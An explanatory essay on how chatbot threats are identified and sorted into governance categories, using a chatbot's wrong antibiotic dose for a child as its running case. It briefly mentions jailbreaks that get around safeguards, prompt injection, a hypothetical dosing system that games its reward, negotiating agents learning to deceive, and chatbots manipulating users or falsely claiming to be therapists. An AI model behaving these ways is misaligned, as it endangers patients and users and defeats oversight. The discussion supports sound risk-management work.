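# Identifying the threats of general-purpose chatbots and sorting them into governance categories

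## What threat identification is and what the categories are for

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a general-purpose AI model (also called a foundation model), which a developer trains on broad data so that it can do many tasks and companies can build it into many products. Because these chatbots can do so many things, their use can lead to harm in many ways. A chatbot can misinform someone by mistake, help a fraudster write convincing messages, or lead users to trust its answers more than they should. Here, a threat is a way a chatbot, or someone using it, could cause harm. Threat identification means listing these threats and describing how each leads to harm.

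A list of threats doesn't specify what anyone should do about them, so the people who write one usually sort the threats into governance categories, which determine who is responsible for each threat and which duty, control or policy applies. Research groups, companies, standards bodies and governments have published such lists, but they disagree about which threats to include and how to sort them. Much of the vocabulary comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which managed risk long before chatbots existed.

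### A wrong dose, taken apart

Between July and September 2025, six investigators typed the same three hospital cases into the free versions of six chatbots. In one case, they asked how much of the antibiotic meropenem to give a two-year-old girl who weighed 10 kg, had a suspected infection and depended on a machine that did the work of her kidneys. One of Claude's answers used correct equations for most of the calculation but arrived at 320 to 400 mg a day. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the medical literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg a day for a child of that weight, so the answer was at most half the right dose. Claude also made an error converting its daily figure into an hourly rate, which came out ten times too high. The patient was hypothetical, and the chatbots tested are now more than a year old, but a junior doctor could have taken such an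 answer at face value and started the infusion.

In everyday speech, "the risk" can mean several parts of this story at once. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines them separately in its vocabulary standard, *Risk management* (2022). The definitions below paraphrase the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

| Term | Meaning in the ISO vocabulary | In the dosing case |
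|---|---|---|
| Risk source | An element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | A model that produces wrong numbers in confident prose; a doctor with no time to check |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in a set of circumstances | The doctor starts the infusion at half the right dose or less |
| Consequence | An outcome of an event that affects objectives | The infection spreads and the child gets sicker |
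| Control | A measure that maintains or modifies risk | A pharmacist's check; a lookup in a drug reference |

The words "in combination" matter because neither the bad arithmetic nor the hurried doctor alone would have hurt the child. An event can also be something expected that doesn't happen, such as the pharmacist's check on a short-staffed night. ISO also notes that controls do not always have their intended effect. Of the answers Hambrick and colleagues collected, 98% included advice to measure the drug's level in the patient's blood, a sensible control that works only if somebody takes the measurement.

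Analysts have some choice in what they call the event. ISO allows one event to be the risk source of another, so a model developer might call the wrong output the event, while a hospital would call that output a risk source and the infusion the event. Both descriptions are correct, but they focus on different people.

ISO defines "risk" as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Safety work uses the word more narrowly, to mean a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity, and that is the sense that matters for chatbots.

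### Why a chatbot is harder to analyse than an infusion pump

An infusion pump has one purpose. Its maker can specify how nurses should use it, and when it fails, the hospital knows whose product failed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature stage by stage and finds many places where established practice runs into problems with "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose systems.

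Safety analysts normally begin by writing down the intended use. For a chatbot, this would mean listing an enormous number of uses. Ziosi and colleagues add that the analyst must also consider unintended uses and any misuse a reasonable person could foresee. They find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

It can also be unclear whose system it is. ISO's management standard for AI distinguishes producers, who develop AI, from providers, who offer it as a product or service, and customers, who use it. Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who trains a model further on its own data starts to look like a producer too. A start-up might put the model that gave the dosing answer into an app for hospitals and connect it to a third firm's drug database. There is no standard method for listing those dependencies or deciding who is responsible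 for what where the parts connect, and Ziosi and colleagues expect blind spots there.

There are also few precedents to draw on. Public databases collect AI incidents, but many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that drew public attention over those that are most likely or most severe. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, similarly complains that governments do not require anyone to report incidents involving medical chatbots, which reduces coverage. An underdose that a nurse caught in time would probably never reach a database. Developers also tend to assess models early, but many harms will appear only after other firms have built the models into applications that large numbers of people use. In practice, an analyst has to choose some uses and work through them, knowing that the list will never be complete.

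### Where identification sits in risk management

Ziosi and colleagues follow ISO's general risk standard and divide the whole process into five stages.

1. **Planning** fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The maker of the hospital app would decide here whether the app should answer dosing questions at all.
2. **Identification** finds the risk sources, events, controls and consequences.
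3. **Analysis** estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The measurements in *User Beware* belong here: the chatbots' doses agreed with the literature 63% of the time on average, from 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, down to 28% for Gemini.
4. **Evaluation** compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage.
5. **Mitigation** reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

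ISO uses "risk assessment" to mean identification, analysis and evaluation. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean only identification and analysis, so readers have to check which meaning applies in each document. The stages overlap in any case, because a good identification session usually also turns up information about likelihood and controls.

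Chatbots lag furthest behind older technologies in evaluation. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Developers of the most advanced models mostly set capability thresholds instead, which serve as a proxy for risk but don't measure it.

When identifying threats, regulators increasingly distinguish three sources of risk: capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting lets it do, through tools, access and the number of users). The dosing error involves a propensity to produce plausible but wrong figures and an affordance, free access for anyone with a browser. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances less systematically. This gap is odd because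 much of the harm from the dosing error depends on who is asking and what they do next.

The results usually go into a risk register. Besides the risks, Ziosi and colleagues want the register to record the scope and assumptions behind each entry, the method that produced it, and the changes from one version to the next. A register can also list a risk owner, ISO's term for the person or body with accountability and authority to manage the risk. The entry for the wrong dose might record that the team assumed only clinicians would use the app, that the entry came from a "what if" session, and that the app maker's head of clinical safety owns it. If the company later opens the app to patients, the assumption becomes false and the owner has to reopen the entry, which they would have no reason to do if the assumption hadn't been written down.

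### Ways of finding threats

The loosest technique is hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorm that a team holds early in a project. The team lists hazards and notes each one's possible causes and consequences, along with the controls that exist or could be added. For the hospital app, the team should include a pharmacist and a ward nurse as well as engineers, because an engineer may think only of overdoses.

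Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) use guidewords instead of free association. The team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to a parameter of the system, then asks how each deviation from the design could happen and what it would cause. If the parameter is "stated uncertainty" and the guideword is "no", one deviation is that the chatbot gives a dose with no sign that it might be wrong. Hambrick and colleagues saw this in all 18 of ChatGPT's answers and in none of Claude's. The team should also try "more", because people who see a caveat in every sentence may stop reading caveats.

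The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses questions to help people identify threats, with words such as "timing" and "amount" to guide the questions. One such question is "What if the doctor asks twice?" In the dosing study, each investigator gave one chatbot the same cases three times, in fresh browser sessions, and the recommended daily doses varied by as much as 1000%, or up to eleven times the lowest dose.

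The fishbone method, or Ishikawa analysis, traces a harm back to its causes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain it with a failed aircraft tyre. The failure is the head of the fish, and the bones are families of causes such as equipment, people, environment and management. The analyst keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. One bone leads to mismatched tyres, and from there to a mechanic who replaced an old tyre with a newer version. In the case of the underdosed child, the doctor accepted the figure because the answer showed its equations, and nobody rechecked them because the hospital had no rule about chatbots. The method handles only straight chains of causes, so it misses feedback loops, and an analyst who forgets a family of causes misses every cause in it. IEC 31010, the international catalogue of these techniques,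 which Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), lists the fishbone under finding causes and has a separate heading for identifying risks.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method, in which the analyst goes through a system's components, asks how each could fail and predicts the effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by tying each failure mode to its causes, to signals an operator could observe, and to controls. The failure modes include hallucination (fluent invention), tool timeouts and automation bias (people's readiness to trust a machine over better evidence). In the hospital app, the lookup in the drug database might time out, and the model might then answer from memory in the same assured tone. The signal would be a timeout in the log, and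 a suitable control would be to display no dose unless the lookup succeeds.

FMEA requires access to those parts, which outsiders rarely have. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) therefore looks for failure modes in public incident reports, which is closer to a post-mortem than to FMEA.

The remaining technique is to start from an existing list. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources for general-purpose AI and is designed for safety teams to use as a checklist. One entry is the difficulty of filtering large quantities of web text, which might prompt the hospital team to ask what dosing advice from internet forums went into the model. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that the catalogue is not exhaustive, and no list is likely to be. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend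 keeping at least two complementary lists and revising them every three or six months. Making a new list takes a lot of work, and they note that Google DeepMind's list for language models has 23 authors.

Koessler and Schuett found more than a hundred techniques and recommended three for identification: the fishbone method, lists and classifications, and scenario analysis, in which a team imagines several futures and looks for the risks in each. They set aside many traditional techniques because engineers had developed them for hardware. But they were looking for catastrophes that could kill millions of people. FMEA and HAZOP seem better suited to a threat such as a wrong dose in an app with few parts. Both depend on the system having a narrow use, though. HAZOP looks for deviations from a design intention, and "answer anything" is too broad to serve well as one. This is probably why so much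 of the work on general-purpose chatbots has gone into lists.

### Threats from a chatbot and attacks on it

Anyone who borrows a threat list should check whether it covers attacks on AI systems, harms the systems cause, or both. Some of the best-known lists deal with attacks, such as messages that hijack a chatbot's task or extract instructions its operator meant to keep hidden. But a chatbot can also cause harm without being attacked, for example by recommending too low a dose of medicine for a child. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics that attackers use against AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, publishes a security and privacy guide and a list of the top ten risks with mitigations. Gipiškis and colleagues describe ATLAS as confined to cybersecurity and AI security, and OWASP's guide as advice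 on good security practice without a broader catalogue of risks.

The two kinds of threat overlap when an attack is the risk source. For example, someone might plant false doses in the database that the hospital app uses, and the app would pass them on to doctors. The app's register needs to include this attack. But a team that worked only from a security list would probably miss honest errors and fraudsters who use a chatbot as its maker built it.

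### Four things a governance category can express

Some categories express the **cause of harm**. The broadest split that Koessler and Schuett describe is between misuse, where people intend harm; accidents, where they do not; and structural risks, where economic, political and social forces interact. Sorting by cause shows where prevention has to start, but not who should be responsible for it. The wrong dose for kidney patients is an accident, so preventing it starts with more accurate arithmetic. That would not stop a fraudster, whose misuse calls for measures such as identity checks, which in turn would not protect the patients.

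A category can instead name the **responsible actor**. Ziosi and colleagues attach a line headed "Who" to every open problem they list. For the problem of drawing boundaries around models that many firms reuse, they name regulators, developers at both ends of the supply chain, supply-chain experts and standards bodies. When so many parties are responsible, each can wait for the others to act. In the dosing case, the model developer, the app maker and the hospital could likewise each claim that someone else was responsible for the last check.

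Lawmakers sort by **legal duty**. Irigoyen and colleagues summarize the EU's AI Act as having four tiers. The Act prohibits some applications, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on high-risk ones, such as medical diagnostics. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and makers of spam filters have few or no duties. The tier depends on the use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no settled use, so one that recommends drug doses is hard to place. As a chatbot, it requires a notice to the user, but a diagnostic product would need a risk management system, documentation and human oversight.

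Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may exploit the definitions to qualify for a less strict tier. Courts could also apply duties written without AI in mind. The lawsuit reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The legal label "systemic risk" needs particular care because it can mean harm from the widespread use of AI across society or, in EU law, a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

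The last basis for sorting is the **type of control**, which is the closest to an engineer's work. Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. In the wrong-dose example, a developer could remove unreliable medical advice from the training data or train the model to decline when its answers vary. The app maker could add the database lookup, and a government could require hospitals to report incidents. Sorting this way assumes that the control works. Many controls for advanced AI are recent, and some have no record of sustained real-world use, so a register can list a threat under a control even when nobody knows how much protection that control gives.

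## DeepMind's list of language model risks, built from research literature

The list with 23 authors that Koessler and Schuett mention came from DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now Google DeepMind. It covers the risks of language models, the general-purpose text generators that chatbots run on. The team worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, finishing more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is the long version, and it illustrates most of the risks with short invented conversations. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter, slightly reorganised version.

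DeepMind released the report, which lists possible harms of language models, together with a paper on Gopher, a language model it had built itself. According to DeepMind's *Language modelling at scale*, which announced both, Gopher and smaller models in the same series sometimes gave incorrect information confidently.

### How the team arrived at 21 risks

The team held horizon-scanning workshops, in which DeepMind researchers from different disciplines discussed problems that language models already had or might have later. The workshops resembled HAZID brainstorms, except that the researchers were not assessing a particular product. To fill the gaps, Weidinger and colleagues then surveyed technical papers on safety and on testing language models, along with philosophy, political science, gender studies, policy papers, reports by civil society groups and news articles. For the 2021 report,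 they also drew on linguistics and race studies and added some risks from their own experience.

The wide reading added risks that a team of engineers asking "what if" questions would probably have missed, such as "exclusionary norms", the risk that a model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children, and so leaves everyone else out. But the workshops included only DeepMind's researchers. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that responsible innovation also requires talking to affected communities and the wider public, and they left much of that for later.

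The DeepMind team grouped the risks by theme into six areas. Both versions of the list give the total as 21, but the headings in the 2022 paper add up to 20 because the team had merged some entries and split another.

The team did not cover models that handle images as well as text, or harms from training a model, such as the working conditions of people who label data. It excluded specific applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, and risks that would require capabilities several years away. It also did not score each risk for likelihood and severity, so most of the entries are closer to threats than to risks in the strict sense.

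| Area (2022 names) | How the harm arises | One risk in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate Speech and Exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or toxic language from its training data | OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information Hazards | The model leaks or correctly infers sensitive information | GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, gave out phone numbers from its training data |
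| Misinformation Harms | The model gives false, misleading or poor information | Someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Malicious Uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | A government finds and censors dissenters more cheaply |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Conversation deceives users or makes them vulnerable | A user confides in a chatbot, and a company exploits what it learns |
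| Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups and harm others | Customer service workers get more monotonous jobs checking a model's answers |

### What counted as observed

Weidinger and colleagues call a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models. An "anticipated" risk has no such evidence yet, but they consider it likely enough to deserve attention. In the 2021 report, observed risks needed a mitigation strategy and tools for testing models against a standard of acceptability, while anticipated risks needed more analysis of how likely they were and when they would matter. Ten of the 21 risks were anticipated, including all four malicious uses, and the other eleven were observed.

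The 2021 report classes material harm from false information as "observed", although its main example is a test in which no one was hurt. Medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". In ISO's terms, the testers had found a risk source but no consequence.

The labels also changed without much new evidence. Disinformation was labelled anticipated in 2021 and observed in 2022, yet both versions rely on the same case of a student who made headlines by writing fake news with GPT-3, and on the same study in which people failed to recognise machine-written fake news. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated. The labels affected coverage, because the 2022 paper discusses evidence and mitigation at length for observed risks and describes anticipated ones only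 briefly, with a single paragraph on fraud.

### False information that does material harm

In one invented conversation in the 2021 report, a user suddenly has a headache, feels faint and sees double. The chatbot replies that the user is probably just hungover, when in fact these are symptoms of an aneurysm and the user needs an ambulance.

Weidinger and colleagues trace such errors to the way language models learn. A model breaks text into small pieces and assigns a probability to the whole sequence by multiplying the probability of each piece given everything before it:

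p(w₁, w₂, …, wₜ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that this product becomes larger for text in the training data. Nothing in the formula measures whether a sentence is true. Removing the novels, jokes and lies from the training data would not solve the problem, because a model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign quite a high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if Leila has no cat. Some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are also true only at certain times.

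There was good evidence that language models make such errors. GPT-3 assigned high probabilities to false claims, and in one set of tests larger models did worse than smaller ones. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it heavily and its rare mistakes would have worse consequences. This seems right for a doctor who has stopped checking doses, but which model is more dangerous depends on how often people act on each one's answers and how much harm each mistake does.

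In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues proposed letting the model look things up in a separate collection of documents, or having it search the web and cite its sources. They also proposed having it decline to answer questions in sensitive fields such as medicine, but that would do little to help the person with the aneurysm unless the chatbot also told them to call an ambulance. The team did not expect larger models alone to solve the problem.

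The argument from the formula applies most directly to a model trained only to predict text. Weidinger and colleagues noted that developers can add other training objectives, and chatbot makers have since done so on a large scale. The formula therefore explains why there was reason to expect false answers in 2021, but estimating how often a current chatbot will get a dose wrong requires measurements such as those by Hambrick and colleagues.

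### Cheaper fraud and targeted manipulation

Sending a million scam emails was already cheap in 2021, so Weidinger and colleagues considered other ways language models could help scammers. Most scams at the time opened with an automated message and switched to a human once a victim replied. If a language model could handle the first few replies, the fraudster would need to spend time only on people who seemed gullible. A model could also personalise the messages, or learn from someone's chat history to imitate them and ask their relatives for money.

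A fraudster or a political campaign could also train a model to imitate the person they are targeting, test messages on the imitation and send the target whichever one got the desired response. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to attacks on neural networks in which an attacker who can't see inside a system builds a similar one to practise on.

DeepMind's researchers had no case of anyone defrauding a victim with a large language model. Their evidence was that small models trained on a person's chat history could predict some of that person's replies, and that two scientific publishers had withdrawn 120 computer-generated papers in 2014. The papers show that people will pass off machine-written text as their own, but they were full of fake references and fairly easy to detect, so they are weak evidence that a language model could produce a convincing scam.

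The main mitigation for malicious uses was to limit access to the model and monitor how people use it. But monitoring works only where the developer or another cooperative company runs the model, and even then the purpose of a request is often unclear. Weidinger and colleagues point out that someone who asks for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may be planning a parody or a fraud.

### Human-like systems that invite over-reliance

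In another invented conversation, an anxious user says they need therapy or a friend. The chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy and starts asking questions.

Weidinger and colleagues explain that people are used to talking to other people, so a system that converses fluently seems to have other human qualities, such as empathy and sound reasoning. Users may then trust it with things it can't do. People respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know what it is, an effect known as "mindless" anthropomorphism. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" may therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance. People may also come to blame the chatbot for its mistakes, which takes attention away from the company that made it.

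Most of the evidence came from older technology. One experiment found that people put more trust in information from chatbots that seemed more human. Google's People and AI Research group found that users who mistook an AI for a human sometimes relied on it more than they should. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was little research on powerful chatbots, partly because few researchers who study how people use computers had access to them. In its announcement, DeepMind said existing tests could not properly assess people's trust in false output.

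The proposed mitigations were also limited. The 2022 paper suggests designing products carefully and filtering out or penalising some statements, such as those in which the chatbot refers to a "self". Its summary table lists more inclusive design and non-gendered voices as mitigations for the whole area. Those measures address a different risk, that female-voiced assistants reinforce stereotypes about women, and a chatbot with a gender-neutral voice could still present itself as a therapist.

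### A sorting rule that mixes harms with routes to harm

The list defines its six areas by more than one criterion. "Misinformation Harms" describes what goes wrong, "Malicious Uses" describes someone's intention, and "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" describes the setting. A single threat can involve all three. A false news story written by a chatbot is misinformation if the user wanted the truth and a malicious use if the user wanted to deceive people, though readers who believe it are equally misled either way.

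Even within the 2021 report, manipulation falls into two areas, with "targeted manipulation" listed beside fraud under malicious uses and "nudging or manipulation" listed under human-computer interaction. Weidinger and colleagues cite the same experiment for both. Two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive each other without anyone designing them to. The experiment is relevant to the first entry because it suggests a technique that criminals could use, and to the second because it suggests that a chatbot might learn to deceive its users while pursuing some other goal.

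The area a company files a risk under affects how it responds. Suppose a fraudster uses a company's model to build a companion chatbot that befriends lonely people and then asks for money. If the company files this under human-computer interaction, it will look at product design, which the fraudster controls. Filing it under malicious uses would lead the company to check who has access to its model and what they do with it, which is more likely to work. But if an honest company's chatbot learned to manipulate users because the company rewarded long conversations, looking at product design would be more likely to work.

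The report also traces risks to their origin, such as the training data or the way people use the model, which is closer to sorting them by type of control. Leaks of private information start with the training data, so a developer could remove the information there. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that the origin is not always the best place to act, and that fixing one risk can make another worse. For example, filters for toxic language wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than that of other groups.

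The team put much of the responsibility on the organisations that develop language models, because few others had access to the models or the skill to test them. It did not assign each threat to a responsible actor.

### The 2023 revision

Several of the same researchers updated the list in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). They extended it to images, audio and video, and used it to check which risks already had tests. They combined earlier classifications, including their own, and kept the structure of six areas, each divided into specific risks.

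Most of the names changed only a little. "Misinformation Harms" stayed the same, and information hazards became "Information & Safety Harms". The biggest change was the removal of "Human-Computer Interaction Harms". Manipulation and over-reliance moved to "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", which is named after what people lose rather than the setting in which they lose it. "Malicious Use" remained and still overlaps with other categories. For example, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person) are listed as malicious use in one table and as harm to personal integrity in another.

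This 2023 paper most clearly follows the original structure. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 resources, most of them arranged differently, and describes both the paper and the original as two-tier classifications with six groups. Some of the other resources have similar headings, such as misleading information and malicious use, but that alone doesn't show that they were based on DeepMind's list. Others are much simpler. Meta used three categories for the safety checks on its Llama 2 model, one of which was unqualified medical, financial and legal advice. The wrong dose of meropenem would fit that category without any need to establish intent.

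Human-computer interaction returned in the 2023 paper as one of three levels at which to evaluate any risk. Weidinger and colleagues work through misinformation as their example:

- **Capability** concerns the model or system itself. Testers can measure how often it makes false statements, but falsehood is a poor proxy for harm, since hardly anyone will believe a video of a cat scuba diving.
- **Human interaction** concerns the people who use the system. Experiments can show whether they believe its output and whether warnings help. Labelling some content as fake, for instance, can make people more inclined to believe whatever has no label.
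- **Systemic impact** concerns society, the economy and the environment. Researchers can track public trust in the media, or how much synthetic content is in circulation.

Under this division, the dosing study by Hambrick and colleagues measured capability. Learning whether junior doctors would follow the chatbots' advice would require studying the doctors.

The levels also have a division of labour, which the original list lacked. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capability. Companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction, and governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact. These responsibilities overlap, and they cover looking for harm but not preventing it. When Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023, most were at the first level and three quarters tested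 only text.

The paper also gives an early view of which anticipated risks had come true, because it labels many of its examples as real or hypothetical. The table matches risks that the 2022 paper called anticipated with the closest examples from 2023.

| Anticipated in 2022 | Example in 2023 | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Imitating a trusted person's voice to obtain bank details | Real |
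| Manipulation by human-like systems | A personalised assistant persuading someone to harm themselves | Real |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Lower pay and insecure work for illustrators and sound designers | Real |
| Code for cyberattacks | Writing code to hack into government systems | Hypothetical |
| Over-reliance | Losing critical thinking skills through excessive use | Hypothetical |
| Damage to creative economies | Artistic styles becoming more alike | Hypothetical |

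The matches are loose. In its 2021 report, the team anticipated fraud by text, but the real example used a cloned voice, which the team had excluded from its original scope. The table is also out of date on cyberattacks, which people have since carried out with the help of chatbots. Over-reliance may have been misclassified as hypothetical even in 2023. Elsewhere in the paper, Weidinger and colleagues cite the news report behind the manipulation case as an example of an assistant that became a "trusted partner" and used that trust to nudge someone into unsafe behaviour. That person had relied on the chatbot too much, but the table's example of over-reliance was the loss of skills, so the entry stayed hypothetical.

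## Three categories by cause: error, misuse and effects on society

DeepMind's list sorts some risks by the harm, some by the intention and some by the setting. Sorting only by cause should be more consistent. Two documents written for governments have tried this, a policy map that a Berlin think tank published in 2023 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Both use three categories: errors by the system, misuse by people, and damage caused by the system's spread through society.

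### A map for the lawmakers writing the AI Act

The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung released *Governing General Purpose AI*, a map of risks by Maham and Küspert (2023), in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft had focused on AI systems with an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. By the summer of 2023, the member states and the European Parliament had both proposed rules that would apply directly to such models. Maham and Küspert describe nine risks, because they wanted lawmakers to see the whole range and not write rules only for the worries of the moment.

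| Category | Why these risks arise | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Nobody knows how to make a model always behave as intended | Discrimination and stereotypes; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents |
| Misuse | Abilities that help honest users also help malicious ones | Cyber crime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse |
| Systemic risks | A few companies develop the models, and society adopts them very quickly | Concentrated economic power and inequality; ideological homogenization; disruptions that outpace society's ability to adapt |

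The categories are separate because making a model always do what its developer intends would remove only the risks from unreliability. Maham and Küspert point out that malicious people could still misuse the model and that its spread could still harm society.

Real models are far from that. Their developers can't fully interpret how a model reaches an answer or test every possible input. Some of the resulting errors are easy to measure. Women make up 39% of American doctors, but only 7% of the doctors in one set of pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared to be women. Other errors are easy to miss, as in a hypothetical accident where developers reward a medical dosing system for reaching the right drug concentration at the time of measurement. The system learns to give surges of the drug that produce a perfect reading, while the patient's levels swing between measurements.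 Claude's wrong dose came from bad arithmetic, but this system would be doing what its developers rewarded.

Misuse is harder to prevent by improving the model, because a better model is also more useful to criminals. Developers add safeguards, but people get around them with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaks. Politically motivated misuse includes disinformation and surveillance. Governments that wanted to read millions of messages used to have to employ huge numbers of staff or rely on software that was bad at understanding irony and context. A general-purpose model could remove that obstacle.

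"Ideological homogenization" is the least familiar of the systemic risks. Developers train their models to follow certain values, and when a few models answer questions for much of the world, those values reach far more people than any newspaper's do. Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps were bad and got only arguments against them, but when she asked why they were good, she got arguments on both sides. A single exchange is weak evidence, but researchers also gave ChatGPT a German voting-advice questionnaire several times, and its answers were consistently closest to the Green party's positions. Letting each user choose a chatbot's values would reduce the developers' influence, but Maham and Küspert warn that it could also create echo chambers.

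They supported a strong AI Act but thought that one law could not deal with so many different risks. They suggested five further kinds of policy:

- education programmes for decision-makers and the public
- redistributive policies
- industrial policy for trustworthy AI
- funding for research on AI ethics and safety
- international agreements

Maham and Küspert do not assign these policies to particular risks, but the categories suggest some matches. Safety research might make models more reliable, but reliable models could still cause inequality, which redistribution could reduce. Misuse gets the least attention in the list, although international agreements could cover biological weapons.

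Like DeepMind's team, Maham and Küspert think developers are best placed to deal with a model's flaws, and they add that companies building on the model inherit any that remain. But they do not expect the industry to regulate itself adequately, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

### A scientific report that governments asked for

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The first edition of the resulting report came out in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

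Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

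The writers make no policy recommendations, so their three categories organise evidence without giving anyone a duty. They define them as follows:

- **Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The report covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. The two entries are reliability problems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.
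- **Systemic risks** result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The entries are effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. EU law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.

This structure is nearly the same as the 2023 map's, but the contents differ. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition had covered. Maham and Küspert's entry on discrimination therefore has no counterpart in the report. A company that copied its threat list from it would have no entry for a chatbot that gives worse answers to some ethnic groups. Bengio and colleagues intended the report to complement assessments of these broader concerns.

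They also warn that the categories can overlap and do not cover every risk, and that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe or that governments should act on it. Maham and Küspert also warn about overlaps. For example, a model that makes things up can help someone who wants to spread disinformation.

### The rule as three questions

Neither document gives a procedure for sorting a new threat, but their definitions suggest one:

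1. Did someone use the system with the intention of causing harm? If so, the threat is misuse.
2. If not, did the system fail, by behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended? If so, it is a malfunction.
3. If not, does the harm come from many people using the system? If so, it is a systemic risk.

Asking the questions in order gives each threat at most one category, which suits a company that wants one owner for each entry in its risk register. But it also hides some causes. If someone uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot write malicious software, the answer to the first question is yes, so the case counts as misuse, even though the chatbot's safeguards also failed. Maham and Küspert treat such cases the same way, mentioning only in a footnote that unreliability matters here because people can get around the safeguards. An engineer who checked only the malfunctions in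 a register would miss the faulty safeguard.

In the case of the child who needed meropenem, nobody meant any harm and the arithmetic was wrong, so the sorting stops at the second question. But if a thousand hospitals used apps built on the same model, they could all make the same mistake in the same week, which would be unlikely with a thousand tired doctors working independently. Both documents discuss how one model's flaws can spread to many applications. The register could record this by listing the number of users as a separate risk source, even though the category is "malfunction".

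### Misinformation by mistake

A man reportedly killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot built on an open-source model. Maham and Küspert mention the case first under misinformation, with a lawyer who relied on false legal research and a helpline that withdrew its chatbot after reports of harmful advice. They mention it again under disruptions that outpace society, with people who had fallen in love with virtual companions.

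Both placements are reasonable, but they suggest different remedies. If false or dangerous statements contributed to the man's death, the developer could train the model to give better answers. If his attachment to the chatbot contributed, accurate answers might not have helped him, and the developer would need to look at how the chatbot handles weeks of intimate conversation. News reports are not enough to establish which of these mattered, or whether he would have died anyway.

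The 2026 report also covers false information in more than one place. It treats fabricated facts as a reliability problem and puts deliberate falsehoods under influence and manipulation. Its section on autonomy discusses how errors and biased answers make it harder for people to form their own judgements.

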